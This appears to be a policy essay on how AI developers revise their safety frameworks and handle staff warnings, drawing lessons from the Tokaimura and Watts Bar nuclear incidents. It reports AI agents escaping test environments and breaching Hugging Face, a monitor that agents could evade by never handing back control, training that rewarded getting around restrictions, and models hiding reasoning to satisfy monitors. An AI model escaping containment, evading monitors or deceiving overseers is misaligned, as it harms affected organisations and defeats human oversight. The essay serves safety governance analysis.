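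Public evidence does not establish critics' suspicion that Anthropic could not meet the old standard and lowered it to launch on time. Anthropic described the ASL-3 launch as a precaution, taken before it knew whether the model needed the protections, and the policy allowed temporary measures if they gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic may also have met the old standard in full, but in that case it could have waited until after the launch to narrow the rule.

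### The end of the pause pledge

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that, under the first RSP, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 2.2 kept a form of this pledge. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would "pause training until" it had that security in place.

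Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

In an appendix, Anthropic keeps a narrower promise to delay, which covers models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It will delay while it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the catastrophic risks. It does not promise to delay if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is when it would face the most pressure to keep going.

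The nearest launch was Claude Opus 4.6, earlier the same month. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that the model could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, but conceded that ruling this out had become difficult and subjective. Two weeks later, Version 3.0 replaced the entry-level researcher threshold with one for models with opportunities to commit serious sabotage and a much higher one for automated research. By Anthropic's own finding, Opus 4.6 did not need the change, though a successor might have.

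Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, it had found its thresholds harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, a single company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest protections. As an example, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". An Anthropic executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if rivals were "blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

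Anthropic had never specified the higher safety levels, so it could have kept the pledge in name by defining them so loosely that any model would pass. It considered this but decided that doing so would undermine the policy's purpose. Openly weakening a pledge is better than keeping it only in name, because outsiders can see what the company has given up.

The old policy already dealt with competitors, which weakens the argument about them. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. It gave up the general pledge before it had faced this problem. Version 3.0 admits that the situation Anthropic fears, in which careful developers pause and careless ones set the pace, "has not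 yet arisen".

The rewrite also added duties. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally, and must get an outside review in certain cases. If it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other developers already create, the report needs approval from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, outside trustees who choose some of its directors. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks fit, but any company can do that, and the old pledge was valuable because it limited Anthropic's discretion over whether to pause. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) followed on 8 July, the fourth revision in under five months.

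### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3. It had previously said it would not release a model with more than "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). Under the new clause, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

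OpenAI presented the clause as a way to respond to changes at the frontier of AI development. The case for it is sensible, since withholding a slightly safer version of a dangerous capability may protect nobody if that capability is already freely available.

OpenAI decides whether it has met its own conditions, and the condition on overall risk gets easier to satisfy as the rest of the industry gets worse. Once a careless company has released a dangerous model, almost any further release seems to add little risk. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far it can relax its safeguards, but the minimum still depends on what the least careful developer does.

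OpenAI did not need the clause to release o3, because it had judged the model below its "High" thresholds. The company does not appear to have announced any use of the clause since.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A company can also leave the text unchanged and announce that the text means something narrower than readers had assumed. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accuses OpenAI of breaking its framework in this way when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

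OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* treats the model as the company's first with "High" capability in cybersecurity, though OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it had reached that level. OpenAI's framework requires such models to have special safeguards against misalignment, which is behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions, such as deceiving them or hiding abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI appeared to have launched the model without these safeguards. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore also broken SB 53, which obliges large developers to follow their own frameworks.

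OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report that accompanied the model. On its reading, the extra safeguards apply only if high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

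Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the launch.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a general outside review written before the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, gives the critics some support. It identified cyber as the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. This was a passing remark, so it does not settle what OpenAI meant, but its writer had no stake in the later dispute.

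OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute, because SB 53 would have let it add two sentences to its framework and publish a justification before the launch. An oversight is therefore more plausible than a calculated breach, although an oversight would not excuse a violation of the framework. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding appears to have become public since.

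Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, settles any unintended ambiguity. The company then aims to clarify the text in the next update. The rule makes clear who decides, but it allows the clarification to come after a launch.

Both companies also have a separate document for their legal obligations. OpenAI calls its version the Frontier Governance Framework, and describes the Preparedness Framework as including practices beyond what the law requires. If courts treat only the legal document as binding, a company could weaken its better-known policy without affecting its legal position.

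### OpenAI tightens its rules

In August 2026 OpenAI moved in the other direction. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the change to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that a different model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the whole framework. OpenAI said that most of the text dated from December 2023 and no longer suited its systems, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

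Some new safeguards took effect before the rewrite was finished. OpenAI now requires a monitoring system that checks a model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. The requirement covers all reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on models at least as capable as its Sol model. Since 7 August it has also covered any use of Astra with tools.

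The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing a run needs, so a ten-day job takes about twelve days on the same machines. OpenAI has accepted this delay, but managers will know how much time they could save by switching the monitoring off. Something similar may have happened earlier. Pachocki, the chief scientist, said the monitoring had not been running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

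Outsiders had asked for a stricter reading of the existing rules a few weeks before. In July, Calvin and the founder of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the model behind the break-in seemed to meet the Critical definition. Calvin noted that the framework requires OpenAI to put certain safeguards in place before it continues developing such a model. OpenAI made its first Critical designation, for Astra, on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). The rollout began two days later.

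### The buckets at Tokaimura

Managers at JCO's nuclear fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, rewrote the working instructions while the official rule stayed the same. The plant was preparing uranium enriched to 18.8 per cent, several times the level in ordinary power-station fuel, for an experimental reactor. If enough of this uranium collects in a compact shape, it starts a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, a state called criticality.

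To prevent this, JCO's licence limited each batch to 2.4 kilograms of uranium and required workers to dissolve and mix the material in equipment that included tall, narrow vessels, from which neutrons escape too easily to sustain a reaction. The process was slow. In 1996 JCO changed its in-house manual, without the regulator's permission, to let workers dissolve the powder in stainless steel buckets. Crews had reportedly been doing this for some years, so the change made a routine violation the written procedure.

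On 30 September 1999, three workers took a further shortcut that even the manual did not allow. They poured the solution by the bucketful into a wide precipitation tank instead of mixing it in a narrow column. The tank held about 16.6 kilograms of uranium, nearly seven times the limit, when the chain reaction began. The reaction continued for about 20 hours, until staff drained the water jacket that was reflecting neutrons back into the tank. Two of the three workers died of radiation injuries, one in December and the other the following April. The authorities evacuated about 160 people who lived nearby and told some 310,000 to stay indoors.

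An investigation committee set up by Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission found that the direct cause of the accident was too much uranium in a tank whose shape could not prevent criticality. It also identified underlying causes: the company had put efficiency ahead of complying with its licence, workers did not properly understand the danger, and government checks had not detected the altered procedure.

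The manual was only partly to blame, because it did not authorise the fatal step. But the crew learned from it that using buckets was normal and the official equipment was optional, and it did not explain why the vessels were narrow. A worker who knew the reason could have seen that the wide tank was far more dangerous than a bucket.

Unlike JCO, Anthropic and OpenAI changed their policies openly and had the right to do so. That right also makes their revisions harder to judge. The people investigating JCO could compare its manual with a licence that the company had no power to edit. SB 53 mostly holds a developer to its own framework, so investigators may have only the developer's previous version for comparison.

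### Tests for a justified revision

Five questions help to separate a justified revision from one made to fit a launch.

- How close was the next launch, and would that model have complied with the old text?
- Did the rule become looser or stricter, and if looser, what now guards against the danger it covered?
- Did the company learn something new about the danger, or mainly about its rivals and its costs?
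- Could someone who was not responsible for the launch have refused the change?
- Did the company publish the old text, the new text and its reasons early enough for people to object?

| Change | Timing | Direction | Grounds | Approver | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's insider exclusion, May 2025 | 8 days before Claude Opus 4 | Looser | An argument about likely threats | The board, consulting the trust | Public, with reasons |
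| Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026 | Weeks after Claude Opus 4.6 | Looser on pauses, stricter on reporting | Unclear thresholds, rivals, politics | The board, consulting the trust | Public, with detailed reasons |
| OpenAI's rival clause, April 2025 | 1 day before o3 | Looser, with conditions | Possible releases by rivals | Presumably OpenAI's leadership | Public |
| OpenAI's reading of its misalignment rule, February 2026 | At the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex | Looser, if the critics are right | Claimed ambiguity | Unclear | In the model's safety report |
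| OpenAI's tightening, August 2026 | About 2 weeks before Astra | Stricter | A break-in and new test results | Presumably OpenAI's leadership | Announced before the new framework was ready |
| JCO's manual, 1996 | During production | Looser | Faster work | JCO's managers | Hidden from the regulator |

Of the AI cases, the insider exclusion looks most like a change made for a launch. Anthropic could remove much of the suspicion by saying whether it met the old standard on 13 May 2025. Its policy already promised a roughly annual outside review of whether it had followed its own procedures, and a reviewer could say whether it had met the standard without revealing any security details.

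Version 3.0 does better on timing, and Anthropic argued for it at length. It does worse on evidence, because much of the argument concerns competitors and politics rather than any discovery that pauses were unnecessary. That fits the pattern Barkett and colleagues associate with drift, though a company could be right to respond to its rivals.

OpenAI added its rival clause a day before a launch that did not need it. Judged by timing alone, the clause would have looked like a rule changed to allow that launch. AI companies release models so often that almost any revision falls close to a release, so whether the old text would have blocked the release matters more than how many days separate the two.

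Developers can easily give poor notice when they change their rules. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to publish changes before they took effect, but version 3.0 also allows publication on the same day. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. The full change log records this and gives a reason, but the shorter summary on Anthropic's updates page leaves it out. Anthropic gave better notice of a smaller change in October 2024, when it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It disclosed that it had just missed the old deadline by three days, and explained that the shorter interval led to rushed work.

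OpenAI's August changes do well on direction and evidence, but its framework had left the safeguards for Critical models largely undefined, so the company was working out what safeguards such a model needed while preparing to release one. Even a strict requirement written in those circumstances can be one that the model already meets.

Developers could prevent most of these disputes by applying stricter rules immediately and looser ones only to models whose training starts after the rules are published. Claude Opus 4 would then have had to meet the old insider standard.

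## Staff warnings under deadline pressure

Outsiders can compare two versions of a published framework, but they can't see that a monitor is off, so a company depends on its own staff to notice and report such weaknesses. A warning can delay the work only if the person who notices the problem is willing to speak, the message reaches someone with the power to order a delay, and that person accepts one. A deadline makes each of these less likely.

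### The emails to OpenAI's executives

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that they worried the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, the New York Times reported on 29 September 2026. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman write in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that the employees sent this warning months before OpenAI's models escaped from their test environments and attacked other organisations. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time, according to the full article, which DT Next reprinted. The employees said the company added no security measures.

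This written warning got further than most. It reached people who could act on it and who understood it well enough to reply, but it failed because they put the schedule first.

New York Times reporters viewed the employees' messages, so the evidence for the warning doesn't depend on what employees later remembered. It is less clear whether the reporters also saw the executives' reply or relied on the employees' description of it. The claim that nothing changed comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously. The article doesn't name the executives who replied. Employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, but this doesn't show that either of them wrote the reply. The article discloses that The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

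Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company was committed to safety, took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He added that OpenAI recognised "a need to move faster" on security, had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing. In his published comments, he neither disputed the emails nor explained the executives' decision. The internal channels he mentioned are not relevant here, because the two employees delivered their message without difficulty.

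The executives may have had better reasons than the ones reported. Staff at a large company raise many concerns, and an executive who delayed a test for every one would finish few tests. But monitoring can run alongside a test, so it need not have caused a long delay.

Outside security researchers described a similar reception. In July 2026 the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems, and Stuckey called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security research non-profit, said his team's report of a serious flaw made no progress in OpenAI's official reporting scheme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. They responded quickly, and OpenAI fixed the flaw.

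### Replaying the incident with monitoring on

OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face also compromised parts of its research systems.

The employees had complained about weak monitoring during tests. OpenAI admitted on 29 October that the incident began in tests where its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language summary of the company's post. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* recounts that people familiar with OpenAI's training procedures had already told Reuters that models under evaluation ran on a separate system, which OpenAI did not monitor by default. They also said that evaluations moved so fast that staff sometimes struggled to keep up.

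OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and replayed the recorded incident through the new system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, Business Today reported. OpenAI believes such an alert would have given its staff time to intervene, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

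The replay supports the employees on the main point. The gap they identified mattered, and some kind of monitoring could have closed it. Thirty hours is enough time for someone to miss the first alert, sleep, and still stop the agents the next morning.

OpenAI's replay of the incident cannot prove that heeding the emails would have prevented the break-in. The replay used monitors that OpenAI had improved after studying the incident, so the executives could not have switched them on months earlier. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit research groups, tested the version of the monitoring in use until 21 July. They found that it checked an agent's work only when the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could postpone the check indefinitely by continuing to work. It is also unclear exactly what monitoring the employees wanted. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and no independent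 check of it has been published.

An automatic alert can also fail to reach someone who can act on it in time. False alarms are so frequent that OpenAI lets only alerts from frontier training wake a responder at any hour, according to Diario TI. Most other alerts wait for working hours. This would apparently include alerts from an evaluation like the one in July, so one raised on a Friday evening might wait until Monday, about twice as long as the 30-hour margin. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would be a large improvement because the activity would stop by default.

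A real case in September is better evidence for the new system than the replay. OpenAI's monitors flagged an unauthorised connection to the internet within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training.

The emails were among several warnings that OpenAI missed. The company admitted that early signs of misbehaviour "could have triggered an earlier response", according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their restrictions. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Discovers More AI Agent Containment Breaches During Hacking Probe* reported that Anthropic also conceded that closer real-time monitoring would probably have caught its own models' break-ins sooner.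 Executives who compared their monitoring with a competitor's might therefore have seen nothing unusual in the two employees' complaints.

### Resignations and exit agreements

An employee whose warning fails can resign and say why, as Jan Leike did in May 2024. Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems much smarter than people, wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. Leike soon joined Anthropic.

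Leike was senior enough to argue with OpenAI's leaders directly, so they had presumably heard his warning long before he left. His statement described priorities and resources but did not identify a skipped test, so it is evidence of production pressure rather than of a particular violation.

Many of his former colleagues could not safely have said as much. The same month, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. The company then released former employees from the agreements. Kokotajlo, the researcher who later complained about Microsoft's test in India, had refused to sign, though he expected to lose most of his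 family's wealth as a result. Few people would accept such a loss, so a company that relies on those who would to report problems will hear about very few.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter demanding a "right to warn" about AI. They asked companies to stop banning criticism over risks, to create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. OpenAI answered that it already had ways for staff to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline.

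Public departures have continued. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher and an OpenAI researcher left in the same week of February 2026, the latter citing ethical concerns. A resignation attracts attention, but a worried employee who leaves can no longer see what is happening inside the company. If the most worried people leave first, those who remain may find it easier to agree to a launch.

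### Doubts about unreleased models

By late 2026, some staff doubted whether companies should train more capable models at all. On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic questioned whether their unreleased models were safe enough for the public, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, two main worries were that training can teach models to cheat on tests and get around restrictions, and that some of the most advanced models hide their reasoning or invent explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some of the sources thought the companies could fix these problems, while others wanted training to stop.

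Some employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quoted Anthropic's spokesperson as saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and reported that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reported that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model so that it could strengthen security.

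The two dozen sources are few compared with the two companies' combined staff, and they do not show how common the doubts are. The fear about profits is a prediction and, unlike the two employees' emails, doesn't describe a decision that an executive made. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* describes a split between rank-and-file researchers and executives. That may be too simple, since the researchers disagreed among themselves and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for the industry to slow down.

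OpenAI had acted on at least one warning by then. In September it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns its researchers had raised. In November, its paper *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described this and other pauses, along with a new requirement for safety cases. These researchers may have had better evidence than the two who sent the emails, and they certainly had a more receptive audience, because OpenAI's models had by then broken into other companies' systems and politicians were asking about the break-ins. Staff warnings matter most before such an incident, when executives have less reason to listen.

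### The restart at Watts Bar

In November 2015, a shift manager at the Watts Bar nuclear plant in Tennessee overrode operators who objected to a step in restarting a reactor. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government, runs the plant. Water expands as a reactor heats up, so operators must drain some of it to control the level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the cooling system's pressure. The normal drain line was out of service. According to the NRC's *Evaluation of Violations After TVA Response*, staff in the centre that managed the outage urged the shift manager to continue with only a backup line, to stay on schedule. Operators told him that the backup would not work and that it was not a good idea to proceed, but he told them to carry on.

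The water level rose from about 45 to 79 per cent over the next hour and 20 minutes. Operators regained control by bringing another line back into service, but they did not follow the written procedure for doing so, and nobody recorded the loss of control in the log.

On 18 December the shift manager told NRC investigators that nobody had raised concerns and that nobody outside the control room had influenced the decision. But in emails he wrote that others had talked him into going ahead, that it was really a senior management decision, and that he had not told the NRC this. In other interviews he admitted that he had suspected the backup would fail and had known that the operators he overrode did not want to continue.

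Under TVA's procedure, plant staff were to "stop when unsure" and not let production override safety. But in NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2020), numerous operators say that senior managers at the site expected them to show that a scheduled operation was unsafe or prohibited by procedures before stopping or delaying it. NASA's managers had reversed the burden of proof in the same way before the *Challenger* launch. An operator who only doubts that a backup line will be adequate can't meet this standard, and neither could the OpenAI testers who felt that a model was "slightly off".

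In March 2016 the NRC formally told TVA that a "chilled work environment" existed among the operators, who believed they could not raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. Such a finding is about what staff believe, so a regulator can make it before proving that a manager punished anyone. This is useful because staff who fear retaliation stay silent, which gives managers no reason to punish them.

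Repairing the damage took years. TVA told the NRC in October 2019 that it was ready for a follow-up inspection, and in December inspectors wrote that the plant "continued to make progress".

The penalties were modest. In November 2020 the NRC proposed fines of $903,471 for violations connected with the restart. TVA argued that its rule about stopping when unsure was only an aspiration, which the NRC could not enforce. The NRC disagreed because the rule was part of a procedure TVA was legally required to follow, but it did not fine TVA for breaking it. The NRC's *Revised Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2021) cut the total to $303,471, all of it for the shift manager's false account, because the agency no longer had enough evidence that the other violations were deliberate.

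The NRC found that the violations had caused no actual harm but could have done so in other circumstances. It is impressive that the NRC pursued the case at all, but the revised penalty came more than five and a half years after the restart, long enough for an AI developer to release several generations of models.

### Protecting people who object

Nuclear companies commonly run employee concerns programmes, which let workers report a safety problem to someone other than their own manager. Staff outside the worker's chain of command investigate the concern, protect the worker's identity as far as they can, and report back. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) encourages these programmes but does not require them. Workers can also go directly to the NRC, which has inspectors at each operating plant.

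These programmes depend on trust. TVA had one, but the Watts Bar operators were still afraid to speak. A programme can also investigate too slowly to affect a decision the shift manager will make in the next ten minutes. They are more useful for recurring problems, such as managers who keep asking operators to prove that a job is dangerous. The two OpenAI employees' complaint about monitoring was of this kind, because it concerned a continuing practice and they raised it months before the incident.

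US nuclear rules also bar employers from dismissing, demoting or otherwise punishing a worker for raising a safety concern with the company or the NRC, or for refusing to do something illegal. The worker can ask the Department of Labor for remedies such as reinstatement and back pay. The NRC can fine the company and can also act against individuals for deliberate breaches. The rules also forbid employment agreements that discourage workers from raising such concerns. An agreement like OpenAI's old exit terms would probably conflict with that ban if it kept a nuclear worker from reporting a safety problem.

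The NRC has tried to prevent retaliation by ordering TVA to check whether planned disciplinary action against workers would break the ban or discourage others from speaking up. Associated Press (2017) reported that the NRC found Watts Bar had not followed these requirements between November 2014 and August 2016. TVA paid no fine because it settled and agreed to corrective measures. An AI developer could adopt a similar check at little expense and without any change in the law. Before dismissing someone who had recently objected to a launch, a manager would have to show a person outside the product team that the reasons had nothing to do with the objection.

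Proving retaliation afterwards is much harder. In August 2020 the NRC accused TVA of retaliating against two employees in a separate case, and that October it issued an *Order Imposing Civil Monetary Penalty*. TVA challenged the order. Five days after a licensing board decided part of the case without a full hearing, NRC staff withdrew the accusation and the fine, as they confirmed in *Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action and Order Imposing Civil Monetary Penalty* (2021). Companies can usually offer another explanation for a dismissal or a poor review, and even an experienced regulator may be unable to disprove it.

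### What AI staff can rely on now

California's SB 53 gives similar protection to AI developers' employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report breaches of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers may not punish them for reporting or use contracts to prevent it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

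The law protects reports to the state's Attorney General, to federal authorities, to managers with authority over the employee, and to certain colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. It could therefore protect the two OpenAI employees' emails, if it covers their jobs and what they reported. It does not protect their conversations with the New York Times, though other laws might.

Whether an employee's complaint about monitoring is protected can also depend on the developer's framework. An engineer who thinks that staff are watching too few tests may be unable to point to a specific danger of mass casualties. But if the developer has promised in its framework to monitor every test, the engineer can report that it broke that promise, which breaches SB 53. The engineer has less to report under a vaguer framework, so a company that loosens its rules may also weaken its employees'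 protection, even if the changes don't mention employees.

Whistleblower protection is less complete outside California. The EU's AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports about breaches of the AI Act in November 2025, and EU whistleblower protection was due to cover such reports from August 2026. In the US Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 that would protect AI workers nationally, including those who report dangers that break no existing law. Representative Suhas Subramanyam complained after the Hugging Face incident that reporting such events was "still voluntary", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. California requires reports of critical safety incidents, but its definition doesn't cover every escape from a test environment, so authorities may learn of some escapes only if an employee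 tells them.

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, the nearest legal equivalent to an employee concerns programme. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Officers and directors do not receive reports that accuse them. This process would have given the two employees a way to get their warning past executives who had already rejected it. But the law does not require the company to delay anything while it investigates, so an employee who reports a problem ten days before a launch may get the first update after the model is public.

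## Nuclear controls inside the organisation

An employee who objects ten days before a launch still has to persuade someone in charge, who usually wants to launch. Nuclear sites try to settle such arguments in advance by writing down when the plant must shut down, who can grant an exception and how long it lasts. They also let an operator stop the reactor first and explain afterwards. These controls can fail, and Davis-Besse had them while its reactor's lid was corroding. An AI developer would probably gain most from the controls that take effect without anyone having to make a brave decision.

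### Removing the reason for the violation

HSE gives managers separate advice for routine, situational and exceptional violations.

Routine violations often mean the rule is flawed. In a study of Dutch railways that HSE cites, 80 per cent of the workforce thought the rules were mainly about assigning blame, and 95 per cent thought they could not finish the work on time if they followed all of them, so stricter enforcement would mainly have delayed trains. HSE recommends routine monitoring, so that people expect someone to notice a violation, but also tells managers to look for unnecessary rules, make the others practical, explain the reasons for them and involve the workforce in writing them.

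Engineers may approve one another's changes to a safety filter without reading them. If each reviewer gets 40 changes a day and 35 only alter the wording of log messages, the company could require a second reader for only the other five and expect that person to read them. HSE also lists design features that make violations more likely, including slow software, out-of-date procedures and frequent false alarms. If a developer's monitoring slows every job by a fifth, making it faster can improve safety because staff will have less reason to switch it off.

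For situational violations, HSE recommends improving planning and supervision and encouraging staff to report job pressures. The simplest change at an AI developer would be to set the launch date by counting forward from the day testers receive the finished model. If the tests take 40 days and training overruns by three weeks, the launch moves by three weeks too. OpenAI booked its evaluators in advance for GPT-4o, which was good planning, but it had already fixed the launch date, so any delay in training shortened the time for testing.

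The remedies for exceptional violations are training for abnormal situations and less pressure to act quickly when something new happens. A developer could rehearse an agent's escape on an ordinary working day, so that the engineers on shift know to stop the run before they consider what the agent will do next.

All this advice assumes the company wants people to follow the rule. It helps an overworked engineer much more than it restrains an executive who has promised investors a launch in June. HSE notes that managers who say nothing about safety can seem to condone violations, but telling executives to send better messages about safety is a weak control on them.

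### Limits with a clock

The licence for an American reactor includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must be working while the plant runs. Each entry sets a time limit for fixing a problem. For instance, a typical plant needs two emergency diesel generators, and if one breaks down, operators commonly have 72 hours to repair it. If they don't repair it in time, they must shut the reactor down within the next six hours and cool it fully within 36. Where the specifications give no action for a particular failure, operators generally have an hour to start preparing for a shutdown.

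The time limit means that nobody has to prove that running on one generator is unsafe, whereas NASA's engineers and the Watts Bar operators had to prove the danger themselves. The reactor must shut down on the third day, even if the plant manager is sure, perhaps rightly, that it is safe to continue.

A developer could write a similar limit for monitoring. If the monitor stopped checking what agents do during a training run, staff would have 30 minutes to restore it before the run paused automatically at its last saved checkpoint. The automatic pause that OpenAI is developing for unanswered alerts would work in much the same way.

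AI developers can set such limits even though they do not know where the boundary of safe operation lies. The limit on generators concerns a piece of equipment, and staff can tell whether it works without predicting the next accident. A developer can likewise decide how long it will run agents unmonitored without a theory of AI catastrophe. Choosing 30 minutes over 60 would be partly a guess, whereas engineers can estimate how likely a plant is to need its second generator within three days. Still, a guess made when no launch depends on it should be better than one made the night before a launch.

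A reactor's operators also know what a safe shutdown looks like. Pausing a training run is fairly similar and may be easier, because the company can restart from the checkpoint and lose only some computing time. The weights still need guarding, much as a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. Withdrawing a public model is harder, because customers have built products on it and need an older version to fall back on. If the company has published the weights, it can't withdraw the model. Limits of this kind are therefore most useful before release.

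Many developers have already promised to stop in some circumstances. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes commitments to halt development if a dangerous capability emerges before the protections are ready. Such a promise needs to specify when it takes effect. OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it confirmed that level on 1 September, 25 days later. It tightened its controls during those weeks, but a less careful company could use the same interval to finish the model. A nuclear-style limit would apply as soon as staff had good reason to suspect the capability, and would require the Critical safeguards until tests showed that the model didn't need them.

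### Exceptions that expire

Nuclear plants cannot always meet every requirement, so they have procedures for departing from some of them. If a worker finds a hole in a wall meant to stop a fire from spreading, for example, staff record the defect, explain why the plant can keep running, and post a fire watch, someone who patrols the area until repairs are finished. The fire watch is a compensating measure, which replaces some of the protection the wall no longer gives. At American government nuclear facilities, a similar written explanation, called a justification for continued operation, is valid only for a limited time.

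NRC rules also let reactor staff break a licence condition in an emergency, with a senior licensed operator's approval, if they must act immediately to protect the public and can see no permitted action that would be adequate. Production problems, such as a late refuelling, don't count as emergencies. An AI developer could similarly let an engineer on shift break almost any rule to contain a model, while allowing no exceptions for launching one.

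Written exceptions address the confusion over GPT-4 Turbo, where the chief technology officer heard a claim by word of mouth that a review was unnecessary. They would also help when developers switch off safeguards such as filters for a test, because an exception for one afternoon would expire that evening and the safeguards would come back on.

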